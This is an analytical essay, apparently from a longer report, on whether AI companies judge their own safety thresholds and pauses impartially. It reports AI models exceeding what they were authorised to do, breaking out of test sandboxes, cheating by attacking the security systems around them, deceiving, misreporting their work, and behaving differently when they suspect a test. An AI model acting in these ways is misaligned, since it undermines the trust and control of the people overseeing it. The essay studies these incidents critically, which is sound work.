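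They object more firmly to how much Anthropic still judges itself. It sets its own safety goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to leave out of its public reports, and so will be "grading its own homework". They suggest promises it could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum level of spending on safety or a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would require Anthropic to stop competing, so the collective action argument can't explain why they were left out, though the company may have had other reasons.

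### Spreading exception or reasoned correction

Shue worried that an exception meant for a rare emergency would become routine. In September 2023, the exception in Anthropic's safety policy covered a rogue actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it covered any developer about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection and so endanger the world. By February 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn the rule to which the exception applied.

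Shue expected a trained organisation to keep using its exception until doing so became ordinary. Anthropic instead rewrote its rule without invoking either clause. It also stopped presenting the situation as rare, and by 2026 it was arguing that competition affected its choices all the time, so its case falls outside Shue's argument about rare exceptions.

The October 2024 change fits his worry better than the 2026 rewrite does. In 2024, Anthropic dropped the requirement that a catastrophe be imminent and the promise to consult governments, and it adopted a reason for loosening safeguards that it had rejected a year earlier. It mentioned none of this in the changelog and gave no explanation on its update page for changing its mind about rivals. But it explained the 2026 rewrite at length and accepted a good deal of predictable criticism.

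Smaller revisions also tended to make the rules easier to comply with. When Anthropic reviewed its policy's first year, it disclosed that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stronger security standard, it decided that the standard need not withstand employees who could gain access to the systems that run its models. It reasoned that theft by a few employees would not much change the particular risks the standard addressed.

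Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but motivated reasoning would also produce reasonable explanations, so the direction of the changes is more informative. A company that only wanted fewer restrictions would not have given the trust the power to demand outside reviews, or begun reporting on models it uses only internally. However, most of the tightening since 2023 concerns what Anthropic must disclose and who may comment on it, while most of the loosening concerns what it must do before it can continue. A self-interested company would prefer that pattern because disclosure is usually less of a burden than stopping, though a company that had sincerely learned it could not stop alone might choose the same pattern.

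Williams and Freund's change of mind is some evidence for the sincere explanation. They reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but largely agreed with Anthropic's reasons after studying it. They could assess whether those reasons made sense, but they did not test whether rivals would have made the world more dangerous if Anthropic had paused. The 2026 rewrite is best described as a reasoned correction to a promise that Anthropic should not have made so confidently. But Anthropic also stood to gain from the correction, and nobody outside the company had to agree that the facts justified it.

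## What AI companies decided when danger thresholds came into view

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to decide what to do with models that might be dangerous. They usually judged the danger themselves, so their decisions give some idea of how interested parties behave when a real threshold is close.

Self-interest could have distorted those decisions even if the companies held some models back, because motivated reasoning mostly affects close calls. Biased companies would probably judge doubtful models safe enough more often than the evidence warranted, and loosen thresholds as their models approached them. They would hold models back mainly when they lost little by it or gained some other benefit. Impartial companies would also release most of their models, but they would sometimes tighten a threshold just before a launch or accept a long delay that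 brought them no benefit.

### The money at stake

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the securities filing described in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company has to keep growing or keep raising money.

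Growth depends largely on releasing better models. If a new model would raise sales by a tenth, each week of delay would cost Anthropic about $130 million in revenue. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reported that the company was also about to sell shares to the public, possibly before the end of November.

### Anthropic's precautions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. These safeguards make it harder to get the model's help with weapons capable of mass killing, and harder for sophisticated criminals to steal the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. But *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company's policy at the time required the stricter standard unless the company could show that a model was far enough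 below the threshold.

Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). This made complying easier, because it could launch Opus 4 with the safeguards in place instead of holding it back. It had also made complying easier by relaxing its security standard on theft by employees about a week before the launch. Anthropic was cautious in judging whether the model was dangerous but more relaxed in judging how much protection that called for, and nobody outside the company had to agree with either judgment.

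Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was unsure how much better the model was at finding those flaws.

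The outside review makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger for publicity, though the company did get publicity from it. The restriction probably cost Anthropic some sales, but only for about two months, until 9 June, when it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with additional safeguards. Its revenue still grew by 144 percent in the quarter when the restriction began.

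### OpenAI's pause, and the release that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons for the pause: the break-in and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" threshold in the company's safety policy. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

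OpenAI also accepted the continuing cost of monitoring its models more closely, which uses extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of the computing it monitors. Outside experts estimated that investigating the break-in took $4 million to $15 million worth of computing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The delay may well have cost far more, but OpenAI referred only to "great cost and delays".

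OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first saying it could not rule out critical abilities. At first only a limited set of organisations had access, but paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

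Much of OpenAI's published case for releasing Astra rested on its own tests. In one, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

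These are large improvements, but they don't settle whether the model was safe enough. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals, someone who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore relies on further safeguards, including automated systems that detect misuse and stricter limits on risky accounts. It used outside testers as well as its own staff, but OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards "sufficiently" reduced the risk, and it did not name the people who made that judgment.

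OpenAI had several reasons to pause besides the danger. It announced the pause just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down, as TechSpot points out. Several senior safety staff had recently left. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, said more researchers would have left without a pause, though he still considered OpenAI's effort legitimate. A company that wanted only to keep its staff and avoid hostile laws might have made the same decision.

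A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic maintained that it didn't need one for its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Around the start of September, however, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The institute had recorded 19 such actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, most of them by Mythos 5 (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

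Given those dates, Anthropic may already have paused some of its training when it argued that a pause was unnecessary. The two are compatible, since the pause covered only some training. But an outsider who judged the company by its mid-August statement would have thought it less cautious than it was.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the two companies' pauses a good first step but said they were still "ad hoc decisions". Each company chose when to stop, what to stop and when it had done enough to resume.

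### The model that OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less prone to laziness but too ready to exceed what users had authorised, and that it fell short in how it reported its work to them (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company also found what it regarded as high levels of deception.

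This decision is harder to explain by self-interest than the August pause. OpenAI based it on its own tests and gave up a launch shortly before its annual developer conference. It also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, which suggests it wasn't seeking credit, although companies do sometimes leak flattering stories.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so an ordinary software firm might have delayed the model for poor quality. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

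### A "low" rating for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, a week after filing its third-quarter results. It rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, a judgment made by its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Its evidence included tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Help Net Security reported that month that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

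The new model also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test. Anthropic admits that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

Suppose, as a worst case, that the model was equally suspicious in Anthropic's tests and misbehaved only when it suspected nothing. An overall misbehavior rate of 3.1 percent would then mean a rate of about 78 percent in those cases. Nobody has shown that the model behaves this way, and models may behave well for reasons unrelated to suspicion. But the calculation shows how much the low rating depends on a judgment about what the tests measure.

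Anthropic resolved that doubt in favour of releasing the model, as the self-serving hypothesis predicts. An impartial judge could easily have done the same after such a large fall in bad behaviour. Anthropic also published the fact that most weakens its evidence, which a company that only wanted a favourable verdict might have left out.

### Thresholds that moved as models approached

The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic raised it in February 2026, two weeks after admitting that it was becoming hard to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. The old threshold may have been badly designed, but Anthropic changed it when doing so helped the company most.

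An earlier promise lapsed in a similar way. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that when the company released Opus 4 at the third level, its policy contained no public definition of the fourth. Anthropic nonetheless announced that it had ruled out the need for fourth-level safeguards for the model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Because that revision came seven months before the release, this case is weaker evidence of a last-minute change, but readers still had no published standard for checking the company's conclusion.

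In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a category of critical risk, according to the headline of Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. This would be strong evidence of self-serving judgment if a model had been about to cross the old threshold, but it may have been an ordinary change of priorities if none was close.

OpenAI, by contrast, applied its existing threshold for hacking ability to Astra and declared that Astra had crossed it. It was rewriting its policy in August 2026 and described much of it as outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It could have finished the new version first and raised the threshold.

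Astra scored 100 percent on a standard test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. A company motivated to play down the danger could have dismissed the score for that reason. OpenAI instead built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. During that test, the model also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

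### How well the self-serving hypothesis fits

OpenAI shelved a nearly finished model, and both companies stopped some of their training, so a crude version of the hypothesis, that companies always find a reason to go ahead, is false. Critics could defend it by attributing every release to greed and every pause to a desire for publicity, but then no decision could count as evidence against it.

A fairer test compares how likely each decision would have been from an impartial company and from one that cared only about its own interests. After the Hugging Face break-in, an impartial company might have paused 90 percent of the time. A self-interested one might still have paused 70 percent of the time, because its staff, the Senate and future shareholders were all watching. With these invented figures, the pause multiplies the odds that OpenAI judged impartially by only about 1.3. Shelving GPT-6.1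 Astra should be stronger evidence of impartiality, because there was less outside pressure to do it.

By late 2026, restraint had become useful to both companies. Nolan observes that they seemed to be competing to look the most attuned to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause. OpenAI's head of global affairs made past restraint part of the company's case to lawmakers, arguing for national regulation in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and promising to slow or stop when the risk was unacceptable, "as we have done before".

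Declaring a model dangerous can help to sell it. OpenAI's critical rating of Astra brought costs and delay, but companies defending their networks also learned from it that the model was exceptionally good at finding flaws. The rating is still evidence against self-serving judgment, but weaker evidence than if buyers had no use for the dangerous ability.

The hypothesis does better at explaining how long the restraint lasted. The companies' training pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic sold a Mythos-class model to the public after about two months. In each case the company that had held back also decided when it was safe to continue. Honest engineers who had fixed the problem would also have continued, and both companies reported substantial new protections. But there is no known case of either company accepting a long and expensive delay while a rival overtook it.

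The changed thresholds fit the hypothesis best. Anthropic narrowed its security standard and replaced its research threshold when each might soon have become burdensome, though OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a clear counterexample. The evidence more strongly suggests a modest bias in how companies define the rules than a tendency to ignore plain evidence of danger. That would be consistent with Kunda's account, in which bias affects people's answers to ambiguous questions more than their answers to clear ones. But this interpretation rests on a handful of decisions, and only the February 2026 change came so soon after a company admitted that it was close to a threshold.

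### Why outsiders can't calculate an error rate

To find out how often a company wrongly declares a model safe, an outsider would need to know about all the models it judged and which of them were dangerous. Suppose a company makes 40 such decisions in a year and outsiders hear of five pauses. They couldn't tell from this whether the company judged all 40 models correctly or missed 10 of 15 dangerous ones.

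The absence of a disaster doesn't show which is true, just as it didn't during the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. Even a pause is hard to judge, because if OpenAI had trained its large model in early August without incident, that would not have shown that the pause was unnecessary.

Outsiders also see only the final version of a risk assessment. If a first draft had rated a model's risk as moderate and managers had changed it to low, the public would see only the low rating. Without the drafts and the reasons for each change, outsiders could not tell whether the managers had corrected an overcautious draft or given in to commercial pressure. Decisions that reflect well on a company can also stay hidden. Anthropic disclosed its training pause only afterwards, and OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when a newspaper found out and the company confirmed it.

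Near misses would be the most informative evidence, because they are much more common than disasters. The UK institute could count 19 unsanctioned actions because it ran the tests. To learn about incidents inside a company, outsiders depend on what the company notices and chooses to report. Until August 2026, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every training run in which models used tools, so there may have been near misses that OpenAI never noticed.

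## Claims that advanced AI is inevitable or urgent

Outsiders can't check most of an AI company's safety decisions, so they often have to judge the reasons its leaders give in public. Those leaders often argue that advanced AI is coming whatever any one company does, or that the world would lose a great deal by waiting for it. These claims may be true, but they are convenient for people who make their living from AI.

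### What the companies' leaders have claimed

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. He argues that if one company doesn't build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He can't see how anyone could persuade them to stop.

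Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the remark in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) and reads it as an echo of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the first atomic bombs.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also quotes him as going on to say that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it.

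Musk's statement supports only the conclusion that staying out is futile. Anthropic goes further and claims that the world is better off because it joined. It has called its decision "a calculated bet", in a passage that the forum commenter kouteiheika quotes with some scorn. A bet can be lost, so this wording is less certain than talk of inevitability. Amodei's phrase "nearly as fast" also leaves room for doubt, since it implies that a company can delay the technology a little by staying out.

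### Citing the race to ask for favours

In March 2025, OpenAI used the race with China to seek help from the American government. Lehane (2025) sent the company's proposals to the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. He warned that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

AI companies train their models on vast amounts of copyrighted work and rely on the American doctrine of fair use to do so without permission. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also asked for relief from 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, tax credits and loans for data centres, exemptions from some environmental reviews, and faster government purchasing of AI.

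Lehane asked that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government be exempt from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that tried to address catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI cited the danger of losing to China as a reason for fewer rules about the risks from its own products.

OpenAI's stake doesn't refute its argument. Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, also told the same White House office, in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, that American leadership in AI depended on broad copyright exceptions. The argument's weaker step is the claim that losing fair use would mean losing the race. American companies could still pay for licences, which might be expensive but not ruinous, and Lehane's copyright proposals don't discuss this option. Anyone who claims an emergency has to show that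 nothing milder would work, and the milder course here, licensing, would have cost OpenAI money.

### The cost of waiting

Writing about medicine in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei comes close to saying that delay causes deaths. He worries that drug regulators will hold up treatments that AI helps to discover, since a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the approval process. But he limits this worry to what people make with AI, and wants stricter rules for AI itself.

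According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, had the best chance of solving the problem.

An argument that delaying advanced AI would lose too many lives has to show that the delay would not save more by reducing the risk of human extinction. As a rough illustration, suppose advanced AI would prevent one percent of the world's deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so each year of delay would result in 600,000 more deaths, or 0.0075 percent of the eight billion people alive. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage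 points, even without counting future generations.

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by 0.375 percentage points. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent could then reject the delay only if she thought a year of extra safety work would remove less than 4 percent of that risk. She might think so if she expected rivals to use the year to catch up. The case for hurrying would then depend on what the rivals would do, which makes it a replacement argument.

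### What the replacement argument assumes

The replacement argument justifies a company's work only if someone else would otherwise build the technology and do it worse, the company won't speed up the race much by joining, and it will stay careful once it has joined.

The evidence that someone else will build advanced AI is strong, since several well-funded companies are trying. It is less clear that nobody could stop them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the companies' leaders are wrong to think nobody could (openparliament.ca). The race depends on huge numbers of computer chips and the energy to run them, and he thinks it could not continue at close to its current pace without them.

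Amodei agrees that chips are a bottleneck. He wants democracies to deny them to autocracies, and thinks doing so would give the democracies a few more years to build AI carefully. He calls this a "slight moderation" and complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even that. So when he describes slowing down as untenable, he is mainly predicting what governments will agree to.

Predicting that advanced AI is inevitable can help make it so. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of inevitability attracts investment, discourages people from considering other futures, and makes risky business decisions look necessary. A legislator who keeps hearing that nobody can slow AI has less reason to try. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay good in many respects but objected that it endorsed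 racing by asserting that others would go ahead regardless.

The claim that a rival would be worse can mean that it is more likely to lose control of its models, or that it would be worse in other ways. Lehane's case against Chinese AI is mostly about the security of critical infrastructure, users' privacy, stolen intellectual property and state control. These are serious reasons to prefer an American winner, but they don't show that a Chinese company is more likely to lose control of its models. Häggström points out that China's leaders are unlikely to want to destroy the world any more than America's do. Someone mainly worried about tyranny may reasonably accept a higher risk of an accident to avoid it, but they should say that they are making this tradeoff.

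Häggström's account of how the leading companies began casts doubt on the idea that joining the AI race has little effect on it. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind. Anthropic and xAI then started because their founders distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but together they increased the number of developers from one to four.

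A company that joins the AI race may not stay careful when doing so means giving something up. Amodei describes AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to impose any restraint on it. He uses this to explain why regulation has failed, but his own company is competing for the same prize and has already withdrawn its promise to pause.

### When joining lowers the risk

Invented figures can illustrate how these assumptions affect the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful firm stays out of the race. If the firm joins and takes the lead, its precautions lower the risk to 10 percent. If it joins and doesn't lead, it only makes the others hurry, and the risk rises to 25 percent.

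Let *q* be the firm's chance of leading if it joins. The risk if it joins is then 10*q* + 25(1 − *q*), or 25 − 15*q* percent, which is below the 20 percent risk if it stays out only when *q* is greater than one third. If the risk from joining without leading were 30 percent instead of 25, *q* would have to be greater than one half. In general, *q* must be greater than (*f* − *s*) / (*f* − *l*), where *s* is the risk if the firm stays out, *l* the risk if it leads and *f* the risk if it follows.

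| Assumption | Risk if the firm stays out | Risk if it joins and leads | Risk if it joins and follows | Chance of leading it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 10% | 25% | over 33% |
| Joining speeds up the race more | 20% | 10% | 30% | over 50% |
| The firm is less careful in the lead | 20% | 15% | 25% | over 50% |
| The other firms are safer | 15% | 10% | 20% | over 50% |
| All three changes together | 15% | 15% | 25% | joining never lowers the risk |

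In the original example, a firm with a 40 percent chance of leading would lower the risk by one percentage point. Under any one of the next three assumptions, it would raise the risk by one or two points. The firm estimates all these numbers itself. Each change in the table is only five points, while Amodei's estimate of the danger spans 15 points, so a motivated reasoner could easily move from one row to another without noticing.

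The firm must also estimate its chance of winning, which founders tend to misjudge. As *Making Sense of the Death Race* points out, people who overrate their chances are more likely to start a company. Because only one firm can lead, at most two can each have a better than one in three chance, and at most one can have a better than even chance. If four firms all join because each puts its chance above one in three, at least two of them are wrong.

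Supporters of Anthropic can reasonably object to the 25 percent figure. A careful firm might do good without leading, by publishing safety research or setting standards that others copy. Eleven companies adopted safety policies after Anthropic published the first one. If such influence outweighed the extra speed, the risk with the firm in second place might be 18 percent, and joining would lower the risk whoever won. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is about this number, which nobody has measured.

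A firm may be right to keep developing advanced AI even if it was wrong to start. Suppose it now has only a 20 percent chance of leading, so that its presence makes the total risk 22 percent. If it closed, its staff might take what they had learned to less careful rivals and raise the risk to 23 percent. The firm could then truthfully tell the public that it must continue, but this would not justify its decision to start, because the world would have been safer if the firm had never existed.

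Even if a replacement argument succeeds, someone who believes in constraints can still object to it. In the original example, a firm with a 40 percent chance of leading replaces a 20 percent risk with a 19 percent one. McMahan requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater than the harm inflicted, and this example falls well short of that.

Häggström also raises the question of consent. He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a one percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people his products might endanger. Häggström concedes that medical rules of informed consent don't fit projects this large, since giving everybody a veto would stop nearly all of them. He thinks such projects should instead have the democratic consent of voters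 who know about the risk.

Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely motives of AI executives, but insists that this explains their actions without excusing them. He compares acting for this reason and for short-term commercial gain to always betraying one's partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The mouse experiment had a similar structure.

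### Critics who disagree about the danger

The companies' critics agree that their public claims are self-serving, but they disagree about the direction of the error.

Häggström and *Making Sense of the Death Race* argue that the companies take the danger too lightly. Häggström puts the risk at 10 percent or more and says developers should have to show that it is small before they release a model. He also warns against setting an acceptable risk for each release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once suggested that a risk of extinction below 2 percent would not justify halting AI. If every new model carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

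*Making Sense of the Death Race* compares AI companies with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a one in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. It treats executives' risk estimates of 10 or 25 percent as probably too low, just as a first-time builder's promise to finish on schedule is probably too optimistic. It also notes that fear of China was not the reason OpenAI's founders gave for starting the company. That fear could still be a good reason for its work, but it can't explain the original decision.

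AI Now and the writer Nicolas Kayser-Bril think AI companies use warnings of danger as advertising. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promised benefits seem to justify any sacrifice. In its view, warnings about extinction also make flawed systems look all-powerful, which attracts investors and feeds an arms race with China. "Flawed" no longer fits the systems well, at least for hacking, where Epoch AI confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a real advance, but a company can still profit from a true warning.

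In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophes to distract politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, whereas cigarette companies said the evidence of harm was too weak to justify regulation. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. The timing is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril offers no direct evidence of their motive and qualifies his claim about it with "perhaps".

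The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* cites as evidence that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published his January essay. Investors had probably been discussing a sum that large for longer than 17 days, so the essay is unlikely to have caused the deal. The article's better point is that someone who calls a technology the most consequential in history is both warning people about it and telling investors that they should invest in it.

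Vertesi and colleagues call such claims "decoys", topics that draw attention away from who is gaining money and power. They argue that debates about extinction let AI companies present themselves as best placed to manage a danger they are creating. This complaint could hold even if the danger is real. But their theory is hard to test, because they think the industry benefits whether it opposes regulation or asks for it, and even when critics join the debate.

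These critics corroborate one another less than one might expect from their number. If Häggström is right about the danger, the companies should be warning people more, and Kayser-Bril is wrong to treat the warnings as a distraction. They could still both be right about bias, because a company might exaggerate how powerful AI will be while underestimating the chance that its own models do harm. Both errors would help it attract investment and continue its work.

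### Warnings against interest, and the critics' own motives

Some critics accept that the race is real. The New Republic argues that even if leaders wanted to stop, their employees would join competitors, investors would sue and China would continue. It calls this tragic and hypocrisy too simple an explanation.

Krueger told the Canadian committee that it is "demonstrably false" to call talk of extinction a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers worried about it decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He suspects executives sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he also thinks they are frightened of what they are building and want someone to defuse the race.

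Altman's record offers some support. Shortly before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He had no AI products to advertise then. But *Making Sense of the Death Race*, which quotes him, suggests that such talk could already attract attention and tens of millions of dollars in funding, so even this early statement may not have been disinterested.

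Companies' requests to lawmakers are better evidence of sincerity. A company that goes ahead only because its rivals otherwise would should welcome a rule that binds them all, since the rule would remove its reason for going ahead. In June 2026, Amodei asked for compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models and for government power to block or reverse their release. He also rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI merely has a public relations problem. These statements go against Anthropic's commercial interest, because the government could use that power on its products too. OpenAI did worse on this test in its 2025 submission, where it asked for a voluntary scheme and protection from state laws, although those laws would not have bound its Chinese rivals.

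Vertesi and colleagues would reply that established companies often gain from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. They are suspicious of Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for an agency to license AI developers. Amodei's proposal would spare small firms because it applies only above a certain amount of computing power, but a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to comply.

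Critics of AI have motives as well. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, faculty and students from a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University, argue that AI threatens the income and status of academics, writers and artists, who therefore accept weak arguments against it. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. They add that critics often present accurate but incomplete information, for example by mentioning the disinformation that AI produces but not the errors in the sources it might replace.

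Kumar and colleagues caution that a motive doesn't refute an argument, and that people whose work AI threatens may also understand the damage best. The same caution should apply to executives. But a biased critic, who may mislead the public or help to delay something useful, can't release a dangerous model as an executive can.

### What insiders expect and the public doubts

If working on AI changes what people believe about it, insiders and outsiders should answer the same questions differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in October, found such a difference. According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the company surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff in August. The two groups had similar views of AI's current abilities, but 91 percent of the staff who responded expected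 AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public.

Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The researchers also fed people's answers into an economic model. The median staff member's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1 percent in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4 percent.

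The staff may know more about AI because they work with it all day. Of the staff, 59 percent said that a task suited to AI took a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26 percent of Americans who use AI at work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of how jobs work. But software companies may have more tasks that AI does well, in which case the staff's experience would be a poor guide to other people's jobs.

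Selection could produce the same gap. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who stop believing it are more likely to leave. For selection alone to raise the share from 39 percent to 91 percent, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to work there. That is a large difference, but a mission as unusual as Anthropic's might well produce it.

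The third explanation is self-interest. Rapid progress would make the staff's shares more valuable and their work more important. The survey can't separate this from knowledge or selection, because the same people have the experience, chose the job and own the shares. Researchers could partly separate them by surveying applicants before they are hired and again a year later. If their forecasts barely changed, selection would explain most of the gap. If the forecasts rose, researchers could compare employees who were given many shares with similar colleagues who were given few.

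A wider group of experts is also more optimistic than the public. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73 percent of AI experts and 23 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on jobs. The figures were 69 and 21 percent for the economy, and 84 and 44 percent for medical care. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) traces the comparison to a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults. Many of these experts presumably don't work for Anthropic or OpenAI, but their careers still depend on AI.

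In the general public too, people who are more familiar with AI seem to worry less about it. Anthropic reports that 54 percent of people who use AI at work every day fear job losses from it, compared with 70 percent of those who never use it. Using AI may reassure people, but people who like AI may also use it more.

Not all experts agree with the companies. AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a lot since then, so some of those researchers may have changed their minds. The result still shows that people with similar knowledge can make very different forecasts.

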